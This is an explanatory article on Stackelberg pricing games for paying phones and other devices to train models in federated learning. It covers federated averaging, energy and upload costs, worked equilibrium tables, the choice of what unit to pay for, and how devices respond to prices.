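# Stackelberg pricing games for paying devices to train models in federated learning

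## Why devices need paying, and what a Stackelberg game is

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays on the devices that collected it. A central server sends the current model to phones, sensors or other machines. Each one trains the model on its own data and returns the changed model, and the server combines the results. Engineers at Google introduced the method in 2016, and the company has used it to train next-word prediction for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The devices, which belong to other people, do most of the computing.

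A Stackelberg pricing game models how the server might pay for that work. The server moves first by announcing a price, and each device then decides how much training to do at that price. The server works out these responses beforehand and picks the price that leaves it best off. The structure comes from a 1934 book on competition between firms by the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

### One round of federated averaging

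The standard training procedure, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each device splits its data into small batches and, after each batch, nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's errors on it. The device may go through its whole dataset several times in this way. It then uploads the adjusted parameters, and the server averages them, weighting each device by its number of training examples:

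new model = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the model that device k sends back, n_k is the number of examples on device k, and n is the total across the devices in the round. A phone with 600 examples counts twice as much as a phone with 300. The average becomes the starting model for the next round, and the raw data stays on the phones.

The repeated local passes deliberately trade more computation on the device for fewer uploads. McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a simpler method in which each device computes a single correction per round. Fewer rounds mean fewer uploads, which they regarded as the main constraint because they assumed a link of 1 MB per second or less and treated the phone's computation as negligible by comparison.

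One image classifier used to test federated learning has 1,663,370 parameters. At four bytes each, a phone must upload about 6.7 MB whether it trained for one pass or twenty. So a device's training cost grows with the work it does, while its upload cost is the same for any nonzero amount of work.

### What taking part costs

Training a small model uses very little energy. Gao, Tavallaie and Zomaya (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection*, measured it on three Google Pixel phones. They reset the battery statistics, unplugged the phone, trained a model on it and read off the charge used by the training process. One local run, five passes over a few hundred images, used between 0.29 and 7.98 milliamp-hours (mAh). The top figure is about 0.16% of a 5,000 mAh battery, and one kilowatt-hour of mains electricity would cover about 32,000 runs of that size.

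Battery use also varies between phones. On the heaviest of the five image datasets, the same job took 2.52 mAh on a Pixel 5, 6.68 on a Pixel 7a and 7.98 on a Pixel 8a. A single price would therefore leave the three owners with quite different margins.

Larger models change the picture. *Moss* (2025) is a method for letting devices with different-sized models train together, and its developers tested it against twelve rival methods on a Huawei Mate X3 phone, a Pixel 5 and a smart TV with 1 GB of memory. A full training run took between 3.2 and 5.0 hours per device with Moss, and between 9.9 and 13.2 hours on average with the rivals. Moss used 7.2 kilojoules on average, about 11% of the Huawei's battery. The hungriest rival used 79.6 kilojoules, or 1.2 full batteries. (The developers measured a few rounds and multiplied up, so these are estimates for a whole run.)

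Data traffic for the largest model on the image task was 557 MB with Moss and as much as 1.2 GB with one of the rivals, which would use a noticeable share of a mobile data plan. Three of the rivals send only the model's predictions and used 12 to 21 MB, but they needed extra computing on the device.

Companies that run federated learning on phones arrange it so that owners hardly notice. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes the systems at Google, Apple and Meta, where a phone trains only under conditions such as being idle, having enough power and being on a network that does not charge by the megabyte. The paper, whose authors all work at Google, reports that current systems can reliably train only models with millions of parameters, and that phones' limited memory and computing power have become the main bottleneck. Participation is a small burden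 largely because the server requires so little of the phone. Training a bigger model, or training while the phone was in use, would impose the burdens that the Moss tests recorded.

Taking part also puts the device owner's privacy at risk, because an uploaded update can leak information about the data used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose update reveals exactly which words the owner has typed.

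### What the owner gets back

Federated learning can produce a better product. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that adapting small language models to how people type improved key measures in Google's mobile typing applications by 3% to 13%. But everyone who uses the keyboard gets the improved model, including people whose phones never trained it. Each phone also contributes only a tiny part of the improvement, since in a typical Gboard run the server combines updates from 6,500 phones in every round for thousands of rounds.

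Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, describe a participation dilemma in which the burdens of taking part are real and immediate, while the benefits are delayed, uncertain and shared among all. They also describe free riders, who collect the finished model but contribute nothing, sometimes by sending the server's own model back unchanged.

A small example, which uses four terms from game theory, shows why goodwill may not be enough. A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result. A player's *utility* measures how well the player does, here as the benefit minus the cost. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest utility, given what the others have chosen. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone.

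Two phones can each train or not. Training costs a phone's owner 5, and each phone that trains improves the model by an amount worth 3 to each owner. If both train, each owner gets 6 − 5 = 1. If only one trains, its owner gets 3 − 5 = −2 and the other owner gets 3. If neither trains, both get 0. Whatever the other phone does, an owner is better off by 2 not training. Not training is therefore always the best response, and the only Nash equilibrium is that neither phone trains, although both owners would prefer that both did.

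If the server pays 3 to each phone that trains, training becomes better than not training by 1, whatever the other phone does, so both phones now train in equilibrium. The server's goal is to pay as little as possible for the work it wants.

### From rival firms to a server and its devices

Von Stackelberg's book, *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* ("Market Form and Equilibrium"), deals with firms that sell the same good. One firm, the leader, fixes its output first; the other, the follower, sees that output and then chooses its own. Suppose the market price is 5,000 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 1,000 to make. If both firms choose at the same moment, each earns about 1.78 million. If one commits first, it produces 2,000 units, the other's best response is 1,000, and the leader earns 2 million to the follower's 1 million. The leader earns more because the follower must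 adapt to the leader's fixed output.

Federated learning borrows the order of moves and changes the rest. The server is a buyer, its first move is usually a price or a reward, and the followers are devices deciding how much to supply. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, survey these schemes. In the earliest one they describe, a mobile base station sets a reward and the phones in its area choose how much processor capacity to devote to training. (Their survey also covers schemes that turn the roles round and let the devices set the price.)

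Five symbols cover the basic game:

- **p**, the unit price: the money the server pays per unit of contribution.
- **x**, the contribution: how much a device supplies of whatever the server is paying for.
- **c**, the computing cost: the coefficient in the device's training cost, which is c times x squared, so that doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.
- **e**, the upload cost: what the device spends on sending its update, however much or little training lies behind it.
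- **v**, the server's value: what one unit of contribution is worth to the server.

A device's utility is px − cx² − e if it takes part and 0 if it stays out. The server gains (v − p)x from each participating device.

### Solving the game backwards

In this example, a single device, A, with c = 1 and e = 2, faces a server with v = 12. All amounts are in an arbitrary unit of money. To keep the arithmetic simple, the server can announce only the prices 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and A can supply only whole units.

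The server moves first, but we work out A's response first because the server's best price depends on it. At a price of 6, one unit of training earns A 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, two units earn 12 − 4 − 2 = 6, three earn 18 − 9 − 2 = 7, and four earn 24 − 16 − 2 = 6. A's best response is therefore 3 units. The same calculation for the other prices gives the rest of the table.

| Price p | A's best response x | A's utility | Server's gain (12 − p)x |
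|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 23 | 10 |

The server chooses its price only after this, by reading down the last column. It announces 6 and gains 18. At a price of 2 it would get no training, since the payment for one unit does not cover A's training and upload. At 10 it would get the most training but keep only 2 on each unit.

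This method is called backward induction. We solve the last mover's decision for every position it might face, then use those answers to solve the earlier mover's decision. The price of 6 together with A's responses is the Stackelberg equilibrium of this small game, though one table isn't enough to define the equilibrium exactly.

Backward induction also rules out empty threats. A might declare beforehand that it will train only at a price of 8, where it would earn 14. If the server believed this, it would pay 8. But once the server has posted 6, A earns 7 by training and nothing by refusing, so it would train anyway, and the server can ignore the threat.

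### Why the price has to bind

The calculation assumes that the server will pay the price it announced, but the server has a reason not to. Once A has uploaded its 3 units, the server has what it wanted and owes 18. Paying the lowest rate, 2 per unit, would save the server 12 and leave A with 6 − 9 − 2 = −5. If A expects this, it will not train.

The same thing happens if the two choose at the same time. If A trains at all, the server's best response is the lowest price, 2, and at that price A's best response is to stay out. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore a price of 2 and no training, which leaves both with nothing. If the server is instead bound to a price of 6, it gains 18 and A gains 7.

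Tu and colleagues point out that a leader does at least as well in the Stackelberg game as in the corresponding Nash equilibrium. They also claim that the leader ends up with more than the follower, which is true of the server and A but not in general. In von Stackelberg's setting, a follower can earn more than the leader if its costs are much lower.

A server can commit to a price by publishing it and relying on its reputation, since a device it has cheated can stay out of later rounds. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe a stricter arrangement, a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that releases the reward automatically once it has validated an update. A binding price is not enough on its own, because the server had to know A's c and e to fill in the table, and real owners have no particular reason to reveal them.

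### Practice and proposal

Paying phone owners to train models is still almost entirely a research proposal. Google's help page for its keyboard, *Learn how Gboard gets better*, tells users that federated learning is on by default and that they can switch it off. The page gives improving Gboard for everyone as the reason to take part and doesn't mention payment.

A price would not obviously solve Google's main difficulties either. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model that Google trained over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning plugged in, on Wi-Fi and sufficiently charged, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server never offered work to 20.5 million of the others, and a higher price would not have changed that. Another 6.5 million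 received work but never finished it, for instance because someone unplugged the phone.

Google has since moved Gboard training off the phones. Each phone now encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and the training runs on secure servers that can decrypt the data only for programs listed in a public log. For the Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Owners can still opt out. Phones now mainly supply data and no longer do most of the computing that a pricing game would pay for.

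Researchers are still designing payment schemes. *FEDBUD* (2026) makes a cloud server the leader and edge nodes (small computers near the network's users) the followers, and solves for the payments by the same backward reasoning as in the table above. *FWeb3* (2026) argues that many recent systems add incentives as an afterthought, and that existing deployments restrict who may join, need a lot of coordination or burden devices with heavy software.

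Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya are more hopeful. They consider incentives essential and write that applications in healthcare and smart cities have gone beyond proof of concept, although the examples they list are research designs. They still class many game-based schemes, including Stackelberg games, as theoretical solutions, because the models fix the set of participants or assume that nobody leaves before a round ends. The assumption that nobody leaves can be far from true, as the 6.5 million phones that took on Gboard work and never completed it show.

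## Choosing what to pay for

Device A sold the server 3 units of training at a price of 6, but a real server has to define a unit before it can post a price. There are at least eight candidates, from processor speed to the measured improvement in the model. The choice matters because owners paid per unit will look for the way to produce units with the least effort, which may do little for the model.

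| Unit | What the device controls | Can the server see it? | Effect on the final model | Where the payment goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Processor speed given to training | Only indirectly, from when the update arrives | Shorter rounds, not better ones | Speed on useless data earns full pay |
| Time saved against a deadline | Processor speed, and partly upload speed | Yes, with its own clock | Shorter rounds | A device with more data takes longer and earns less |
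| Local iterations | Number of training steps per round | No, it sees only the finished update | More progress per round, up to a point | Late steps that barely help earn as much as early ones |
| Relative local accuracy | How closely it fits its own data | No, checking requires the device's data | Fewer rounds, but the worst device sets the number | A perfect fit to a tiny dataset earns full pay |
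| Amount of data | How many examples it trains on | No, it relies on the device's count | Higher accuracy, with diminishing returns | Copied or mislabelled examples earn full pay |
| Probability of taking part | How often it joins | Yes, over many rounds | A model that represents more devices | Regular attenders with poor data earn most |
| Privacy given up | How little noise it adds to its update | No, the noise looks like part of the update | Less noise, so higher accuracy | Owners with worthless data can sell their privacy cheaply |
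| Measured improvement | Its own data and effort, but not what others send | Yes, if it has test data and time to compare models | Direct | Good work earns little if others sent something similar |

### Speed

In the standard procedure, the server waits for every update before averaging, so the slowest device sets the length of the round. Sarikaya and Ercetin (2019), in *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning*, propose paying each device for processor power, measured in cycles per second, to shorten the wait. They cite tests on Amazon's rented computers in which some machines ran five times slower than the typical one. In their model, each device's time also varies at random, so the server waits longer for a larger group. If ten identical devices each need a minute on average, the last finishes after 2.9 minutes on average.

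In simulated training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with a fixed budget, hiring more devices at first cut the total time to reach a target error because training on more varied data took fewer rounds. Past a certain number of devices, the total time rose because the longer wait in each round outweighed the benefit of the extra data.

A device's processor often has work other than training. In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Joint Resource Allocation in Blockchain-based Federated Learning* (2022), the server posts one price for processor speed used in training and another for speed used in mining, the computation that adds records to a blockchain. Either way, the server can't observe processor speed directly. It observes only when the update arrives, which also depends on the connection and on how much data the device processed.

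*Price-Discrimination Game for Distributed Resource Management in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) bases payment on arrival time. The server sets a deadline and pays each device for every second by which it beats the deadline, or nothing if it misses it.

Paying devices for each second they save before the deadline can favor those with less data, because data takes time to process. Suppose device A has 600 examples and device B has 300. Both train on 15 examples a second and need 10 seconds to upload, and the deadline is 60 seconds. A finishes after 50 seconds and saves 10, while B finishes after 30 and saves 30. At the same price per second, B earns three times as much for half the data. Zhang and colleagues can correct for this because they set a separate price for each device, and the price that gets a device to finish by a given time rises with the cube of its dataset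 size. To set these prices, the server needs detailed information about each device's costs.

### Training effort

A server can also pay for how thoroughly a device trains. *A Crowdsourcing Framework for On-Device Federated Learning* (Pandey, Tran and colleagues, 2019) measures this with relative local accuracy, θ, which is the share of the possible improvement on its own data that the device has not made. A θ of 1 means no progress, and 0 means the best model that the data allows. At a reward rate r, the device earns r(1 − θ).

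The number of training steps grows with log(1/θ), where θ is the fraction of the error that remains. If seven steps halve the error, fourteen leave a quarter of it and twenty-one leave an eighth. With a flat price per step, the device earns the same for every seven steps. With a price r on 1 − θ, it earns 0.5r for the first seven steps, 0.25r for the next seven and 0.125r for the seven after that, in proportion to the progress made.

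The server benefits by needing fewer rounds, but the worst device determines how many it needs. The number of rounds is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the largest in the group. If A and B reach 0.2 and C stops at 0.6, the factor is 2.5, twice what it would be if C also reached 0.2. Paying A to go from 0.2 to 0.1 would not reduce the number of rounds. The formula holds for simple models such as logistic regression, whose error has a single lowest point, but not for neural networks in general.

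The payment also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. An owner with 50 photos and an owner with 5,000 earn the same for the same θ, although the smaller set is far quicker to fit. The server has to trust the reported θ, because only someone with the data can work out how good the local model could have been.

### Data

Dataset size is the simplest measure of contribution, and many schemes use it. In *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025), organisations such as hospitals and banks each choose how much data to contribute. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026), each device trains on a random subset of its examples, whose size it chooses between a minimum and a maximum.

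The server usually can't verify how many examples a device trained on, so it relies on the device's own count. Tu and colleagues call this self-reporting and describe it as the most straightforward way to evaluate a contribution. In federated averaging, the reported count also sets the device's weight in the average. A phone that reports 6,000 examples when it has 600 would collect ten times the pay and have up to ten times the influence on the model. Even an accurate count may be a poor measure of contribution. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* that there is no explicit linear relation between the size of one participant's dataset and the accuracy of the global model, and that a large amount of low-quality data may not help at all.

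*Data Assetization via Resources-decoupled Federated Learning* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) prices quantity and quality together. A data owner's contribution is the number of examples times a quality score, so 300 examples of quality 0.3 count the same as 100 of quality 0.9. The model owner announces a total payment, and the data owners divide it in proportion to their contributions. They then pay computing centres to do the training, because large models need more computing power than the owners' machines have. By the paper's estimate, a single Nvidia H100 processor would take 133 days to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens (pieces of words). The data therefore has to be sent to the computing centre, which gives up the main attraction of federated learning, that data stays with its owner.

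The quality score starts as the owner's own report, and owners gain by exaggerating it. In tests on image datasets, an owner's earnings rose steadily as its report went from 60% too low to 60% too high. When a fifth of the owners overstated their quality by 60%, the finished model was less accurate than with honest reports.

After a few rounds, the scheme replaces the report with the fall in training loss (the model's error on the data it is learning from) during local training. Training produces this figure anyway. Recalculating the payments after the third round gave more accurate models on all three image sets than keeping the original reports. But the fall in loss measures only how fast the model learned an owner's data. A thousand near-identical photos could score well because they are easy to learn, while adding almost nothing to the global model.

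### Attendance

Most schemes pick a fixed group of devices with the most data or the fastest processors, so the model reflects only that group. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes paying each device for the probability that it joins a round. If a device's price is 8 and it joins a quarter of the time, it earns 8 × 0.25 = 2.

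The server gives more weight to updates from devices that join rarely, so that devices that join often don't dominate the model. An update from a device that joins one round in four counts four times as much as one from a device that joins every round. On average, the result is the same as if every device had joined every round. The server offers higher prices to devices with higher costs because it needs their data too. If an owner wants the finished model badly enough, the price can be negative, meaning the owner pays to take part. In tests on real hardware, training on MNIST reached the same accuracy in 69% less time than with a single price for all devices and the same budget.

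Attendance is easy to observe, but Luo and colleagues note that the devices that join most may have little or very skewed data. They adjust each device's price with a formula that predicts how its data and attendance will affect the model. The owner also does not fully control attendance, as the unfinished Gboard work showed.

### Privacy

A device can limit what its update reveals about its data by adding random noise before it uploads. *Trading Data For Learning* (Hu and Gong, 2020) proposes paying device owners to add less noise. It uses a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn about any one example. Each owner chooses a privacy budget, ρ, and a larger budget means less noise and more leakage. The leakage adds up over the rounds, so a device that trains for 500 rounds uses a five-hundredth of its budget in each. The server announces a total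 reward, which the owners divide in proportion to their budgets.

The server needs to know how noise affects accuracy to judge what a budget is worth. Hu and Gong assume that accuracy ranges from 0.5, which is random guessing on a yes-or-no question, to 1 with no noise. In their simulations, a model has 1,000 parameters, each device has 1,000 examples and training lasts 500 rounds. If every owner chooses the same budget ρ, their formula gives an accuracy of 0.55 for ρ = 0.001, 0.75 for 0.01, 0.95 for 0.1 and 0.995 for 1. They chose this curve for its shape and did not train a model to check it.

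The scheme also depends on every device having the same amount of data. Larger datasets need less noise for the same privacy budget, and in the formula the error from noise falls with the square of the number of examples. An owner with 10,000 examples would cause a hundredth of the error of an owner with 1,000, at the same privacy budget and for the same pay.

In Hu and Gong's simulations, each owner placed a random value on privacy, and owners who valued it highly did not sell. When the range of values was wider, fewer owners took part and the server did worse. A model trained this way would lean towards people who care little about privacy, whose data may differ from everyone else's. The server also can't tell from a single update how much noise the device added, so an owner could sell a privacy budget of 0.1 and add the noise for a budget of 0.01.

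### Improvement itself

All of these except Zhao and colleagues' quality score are inputs. Inputs are convenient to pay for because an owner can decide how much to supply and knows roughly what it will cost. The server's goal is a better model, though, and it could pay for improvement directly, measured by comparing the model's performance with and without a device's update.

One problem with paying participants for their contribution is that it depends on who else took part. In a worked example from Zeng and colleagues, a model trained by one participant alone is worth 10. Adding that participant to one partner raises the model's value by 25, to another partner by 45, and to both by 60, though its work may be the same in each case. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages these gains over every order in which the participants could have joined, which gives 35 here.

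Small contributions are also hard to detect. On a test set of 10,000 images, one image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If a round with 6,500 phones raises accuracy by 0.1 points, the average phone's share is about 0.000015 points, and removing one phone would probably not change the model's answer on any image. Loss is a finer measure than accuracy, but it also varies with the random choice of training examples.

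If a server pays for results, a device's owner must decide how much to train before knowing what the work will earn. An honest device can also lose money because other devices sent similar updates. For these reasons, most servers in the literature pay for an input and use an assumed curve to estimate the resulting accuracy.

### The accuracy curves that servers assume

The usual curve is logarithmic:

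accuracy = β ln(1 + σ × data) + γ

Here γ is the starting level, β sets the size of the gain and σ controls how quickly accuracy rises with the total number of examples. In *Incentive-Aware Resource Allocation Using Double Auction for Many-to-Many Federated Learning*, Wang and Yen fitted this curve to models trained by ten devices on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photos. For MNIST they found β = 0.0095, σ = 138 and γ = 0.8442, and for CIFAR-10 β = 0.087, σ = 0.0013 and γ = 0.3296. Their scheme is an auction, but the curve works equally well with a posted price.

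If A, B and C bring 10,000 examples each, the fitted curves give these accuracies:

| Devices taking part | Total examples | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 97.85% | 55.92% |
| A and B | 20,000 | 98.51% | 61.63% |
| A, B and C | 30,000 | 98.89% | 65.05% |

On CIFAR-10, C adds 3.4 points of accuracy as the third device but would have added 5.7 as the second, so the server's value per unit, v, can't really be constant. If a point of accuracy is worth 100 to the server, another 1,000 photos are worth about 77 when it already has 10,000 and about 28 when it has 30,000. A fixed v is reasonable only when the contributions are small compared with what the server already has.

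The fit is reliable only within the range Wang and Yen measured, up to about 50,000 examples. With no data, the CIFAR-10 curve gives 33% accuracy, although guessing among ten kinds of object would give 10%. The MNIST curve passes 100% at about 96,000 examples. Wang and Yen also assume that every device's data is a random draw from the same pool, which is rarely true of people's phones. The curve gives the accuracy of the finished model but doesn't show what one more round adds, so a server can't use it to set a new price each round.

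Pandey and colleagues use an exponent form instead:

server's satisfaction = 1 − 10^−(a·y + b)

y measures how much progress the training makes, and a and b set the curve's shape. With at most ten rounds, y is 10 × (1 − θ), where θ is the worst device's value. With the paper's values of a = 0.3 and b = 0, satisfaction is 0.50 when θ is 0.9, 0.75 at 0.8, 0.94 at 0.6 and 0.996 at 0.2. Unlike the logarithm, this curve levels off below 1. But a and b were chosen by hand, and with another of the paper's settings, b = −1, satisfaction is negative until y passes 3.3.

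Zhang and colleagues take a formula from learning theory, an upper limit on how far the model's loss is from the best possible:

1/√(rounds × data) + 1/rounds

With 100 rounds and 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011. Quadrupling the data lowers it only to 0.0105, because the 0.01 term comes from the number of rounds.

### A rule for choosing

The server should pay for the unit closest to model improvement that it can check itself and the device owner can control. The best unit depends on what is limiting the model. If the devices have similar data and the server mainly wants to finish sooner, paying for time saved is enough, and the server can measure that with a clock. If the model does badly for people whose phones rarely connect, paying devices for taking part is better, with some minimum standard for their data. With a handful of hospitals, the server can compare models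 trained with and without each one and pay for the difference. With thousands of phones in a round it can't, so it has to pay for an input and check a sample of devices.

Before posting a price, the server should also work out the cheapest way for owners to produce the unit it pays for without helping the model, such as copying photos or overstating their quality. If that costs less than the payment, some owners will do it, and the server needs a way to detect this or a different unit to pay for.

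The choice also depends on how the device's cost grows. In the models of Sarikaya and Ercetin and of Luo and colleagues, the cost rises with the square of the contribution, as it does for device A, so a slightly higher price brings slightly more work. The energy needed to process data at a fixed speed rises linearly with the amount of data. If a device had that cost and no other limit, it would train on either all its data or none.

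## How a device responds to a price

A device offered a price decides whether to train and how much. Its computing cost and upload cost affect these two decisions differently.

### Three devices and one price

Devices A, B and C all sell training by the unit. As before, a device's profit is px − cx² − e if it takes part and 0 if it stays out. A is a recent phone on good Wi-Fi, with c = 1 and e = 1. B has c = 2 and e = 2. C is an old phone with a weak signal, and has c = 4 and e = 4. (A's upload cost was 2 in the earlier example. It is now 1, and devices can supply fractions of a unit.)

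A little more training earns the device p per unit and adds 2cx per unit to its computing cost. The device gains by training more as long as p is larger than 2cx, so it stops where the two are equal:

x = p / (2c)

With this contribution its profit is p²/(4c) − e. That is at least zero when

p ≥ 2√(ce)

which gives the device's lowest acceptable price: 2 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C.

| Price | A supplies (profit) | B supplies (profit) | C supplies (profit) |
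|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (0) | stays out | stays out |
| 4 | 2 (3) | 1 (0) | stays out |
| 6 | 3 (8) | 1.5 (2.5) | stays out |
| 8 | 4 (15) | 2 (6) | 1 (0) |
| 10 | 5 (24) | 2.5 (10.5) | 1.25 (2.25) |

A device that would earn exactly zero is indifferent, and the table assumes that it takes part.

The lowest price a device will accept equals its lowest average cost per unit. The average cost is high when the device trains very little, because the upload cost is spread over few units, and when it trains a lot, because each extra unit is expensive to compute. The average, cx + e/x, is lowest at x = √(e/c), which is 1 unit for all three devices, so each device supplies either nothing or at least 1 unit. For example, C supplies nothing at a price of 7.99 and 1 unit at a price of 8.

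Suppose B moves somewhere with poor reception and its upload cost e rises from 2 to 8. Its lowest acceptable price rises from 4 to 8. At a price of 10 it still supplies 2.5 units, because e does not appear in x = p/(2c), but its profit falls from 10.5 to 4.5. If its computing cost c doubled instead, from 2 to 4, it would supply half as much at any price it accepted, and its lowest acceptable price would rise to about 5.7.

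### Where the squared cost comes from

The squared cost has a physical basis when x is processor speed. A chip's power draw depends on its voltage squared times its clock frequency. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and if voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of the frequency. The time a job takes falls in proportion to speed, so the energy for the whole job rises with the square of the speed.

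*Energy Efficient Federated Learning Over Wireless Communication Networks* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula for computing energy, and calculates upload energy as the phone's transmission power multiplied by the upload time. *Pinching Antennas-Assisted Low-Latency Federated Learning Over Multi-User Wireless Networks* (2026) adds the same two terms together for each round.

When x is an amount of data, squaring it in the cost is mostly a convention. In *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning* (2025), a device has one cost that rises with the square of the amount of new data it collects and another that rises with the square of the amount it trains on. The stated reasons are that costs should rise faster than the data volume and that other researchers commonly use squares.

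Recent measurements cast doubt on the physical version too. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) used battery readings to estimate the power of processor cores on a Google Pixel 8 Pro and a Samsung A16 at their lowest and highest speeds. It compared the results with the formula that uses only frequency, with the constant fitted as an average of the two speeds. At the lowest speed, the formula's result was 42% to 46% too low. At the highest speed, it was 3.6 to 10.6 times the measured power, depending on the type of core. A formula that also used the voltage stayed within 5%.

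The frequency-only formula overstates how much energy use rises with frequency, because voltage rises much more slowly than frequency. On the Pixel's fastest core, the clock rose nearly sixfold, from 0.5 to 2.91 GHz, while the voltage rose only from 0.53 to 1.20 volts. The energy for a given job rose about 5.5 times, while the formula predicts 34 times.

A server that relied on the formula would therefore overestimate the cost of fast training, probably pay too much for it, and misjudge how devices respond to price. If the cost is c times x to the power k, a device's best response to a doubled price is to train 1.4 times as much when k = 3, twice as much when k = 2, and four times as much when k = 1.5. On the Pixel's fastest core, energy rose almost in proportion to speed. If it did so at every speed in between, a phone paid per unit of speed would run at either its highest or its lowest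 speed. The researchers measured only each core's lowest and highest speeds, so the cost could still curve upwards between them.

The squared cost is still a reasonable choice for a worked example, because it gives a device one best amount of training that is easy to calculate. A server setting real prices would have to measure how its devices' costs grow as they train more.

### Paying for accuracy over many rounds

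The costs of A, B and C each include only one upload. Real training takes many rounds, and a device that trains more in each round may need fewer of them. *A Crowdsourcing Framework for On-Device Federated Learning*, by Pandey and colleagues, models this effect. As before, the server pays r(1 − θ) for a relative local accuracy of θ, and a lower θ means more training.

The measure θ and the rule that the number of rounds grows as 1/(1 − θ) come from *Distributed Optimization with Arbitrary Local Solvers* (Ma, Konečný and colleagues, 2015), which studied how to split a calculation among computers in a network. The paper pointed out that the rule limits what extra local work can achieve. A group that lowers θ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the number of rounds by 44%. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0, a perfect local solution, would cut the remaining rounds by only 10%.

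The device needs γ ln(1/θ) local training steps in each round, where γ depends on how much data the device has and how hard that data is to fit. A perfect local solution (θ = 0) would take infinitely many steps.

**Upload time.** The time T for one upload is the size of the update divided by the connection speed:

T = size / (B log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio))

Here B is the bandwidth, the width of the radio channel the device can use, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the strength of the signal divided by that of the background noise. The 6.7 MB update from the earlier image classifier is about 53 million bits. On a 1 MHz channel with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, the formula gives 4 million bits per second, so the upload takes about 13 seconds. If the signal is 3 times as strong as the noise, it takes about 27 seconds. The formula gives the theoretical maximum speed, so real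 uploads take longer. Pandey and colleagues treat the bandwidth as given, although a server could also choose it.

The device's cost is the number of rounds times the cost of each round:

cost = (1 + θ) × (νT + (1 − ν)γ ln(1/θ))

The weight ν, between 0 and 1, measures how much the owner cares about upload time compared with computing. The factor 1 + θ approximates 1/(1 − θ) when θ is small. The device chooses θ to maximize its profit, r(1 − θ) − cost.

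### A worse connection can mean more training

If a device lowers θ slightly, it gains in two ways. The server pays it more, and training takes fewer rounds, each of which costs νT + (1 − ν)γ ln(1/θ). Against that, it has to do more steps in every round. At the best θ, the gains and the cost are equal:

r + νT + (1 − ν)γ ln(1/θ) = (1 − ν)γ (1 + θ)/θ

Dividing by (1 − ν)γ and rearranging gives the response formula:

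1/θ + ln θ = (r + νT) / ((1 − ν)γ) − 1

The left side grows as θ shrinks, so anything that raises the right side makes the device train more. A higher reward and a longer upload time both do this.

Take ν = 0.5, γ = 1 and r = 2, with T in arbitrary units. The right side is then 3 + T, and trying values of θ until the two sides match gives:

| Upload time T | Right side | θ | Training steps per round, ln(1/θ) |
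|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.195 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.174 | 1.75 |
| 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.167 | 1.79 |

Doubling the upload time makes the device train about 7% more per round, because more training per round means fewer rounds and so fewer uploads. Reward and upload time enter the formula together as r + νT, so raising T by 0.5 changes θ by the same amount as raising the reward by 0.25.

A device responds fairly weakly to the reward r. At T = 0.5, raising r from 2 to 3 lowers θ from 0.195 to 0.133, which takes 23% more training steps. Doubling r from 2 to 4 increases the number of steps by 39%.

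Just after deriving the formula, Pandey and colleagues say that θ is larger when the channel is poor, which would mean less local training. This looks like a slip, because their formula and later plots show the opposite. They explain the plots by saying that devices iterate more locally to avoid uploading. A server that followed the remark would expect too little work from devices with poor connections.

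The curves in *Federated Learning for Edge Networks* (Khan, Pandey and colleagues, 2019) also agree with the formula. The simulation had five devices with equal amounts of data and different connections, training a simple classifier on the MNIST digits. As the reward rose, every device trained to a lower θ, though by different amounts. One device, picked at random, also did more local training as its uploads got slower. This is only weak confirmation, because the two papers share three authors and use closely related models. The curves show calculated best responses, not the observed behavior of phone owners.

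Better evidence comes from *Cost-Effective Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2021), whose model has no prices or selfish devices. One planner chooses the number of local training steps to minimize a combined measure of time and energy. The paper proves that this measure first falls and then rises as the number of steps increases, and that the best number rises when uploading takes more time or energy relative to computing. In one simulation, cutting the energy for each step from 0.01 to 0.002 joules raised the best number of steps from 14 to 20.

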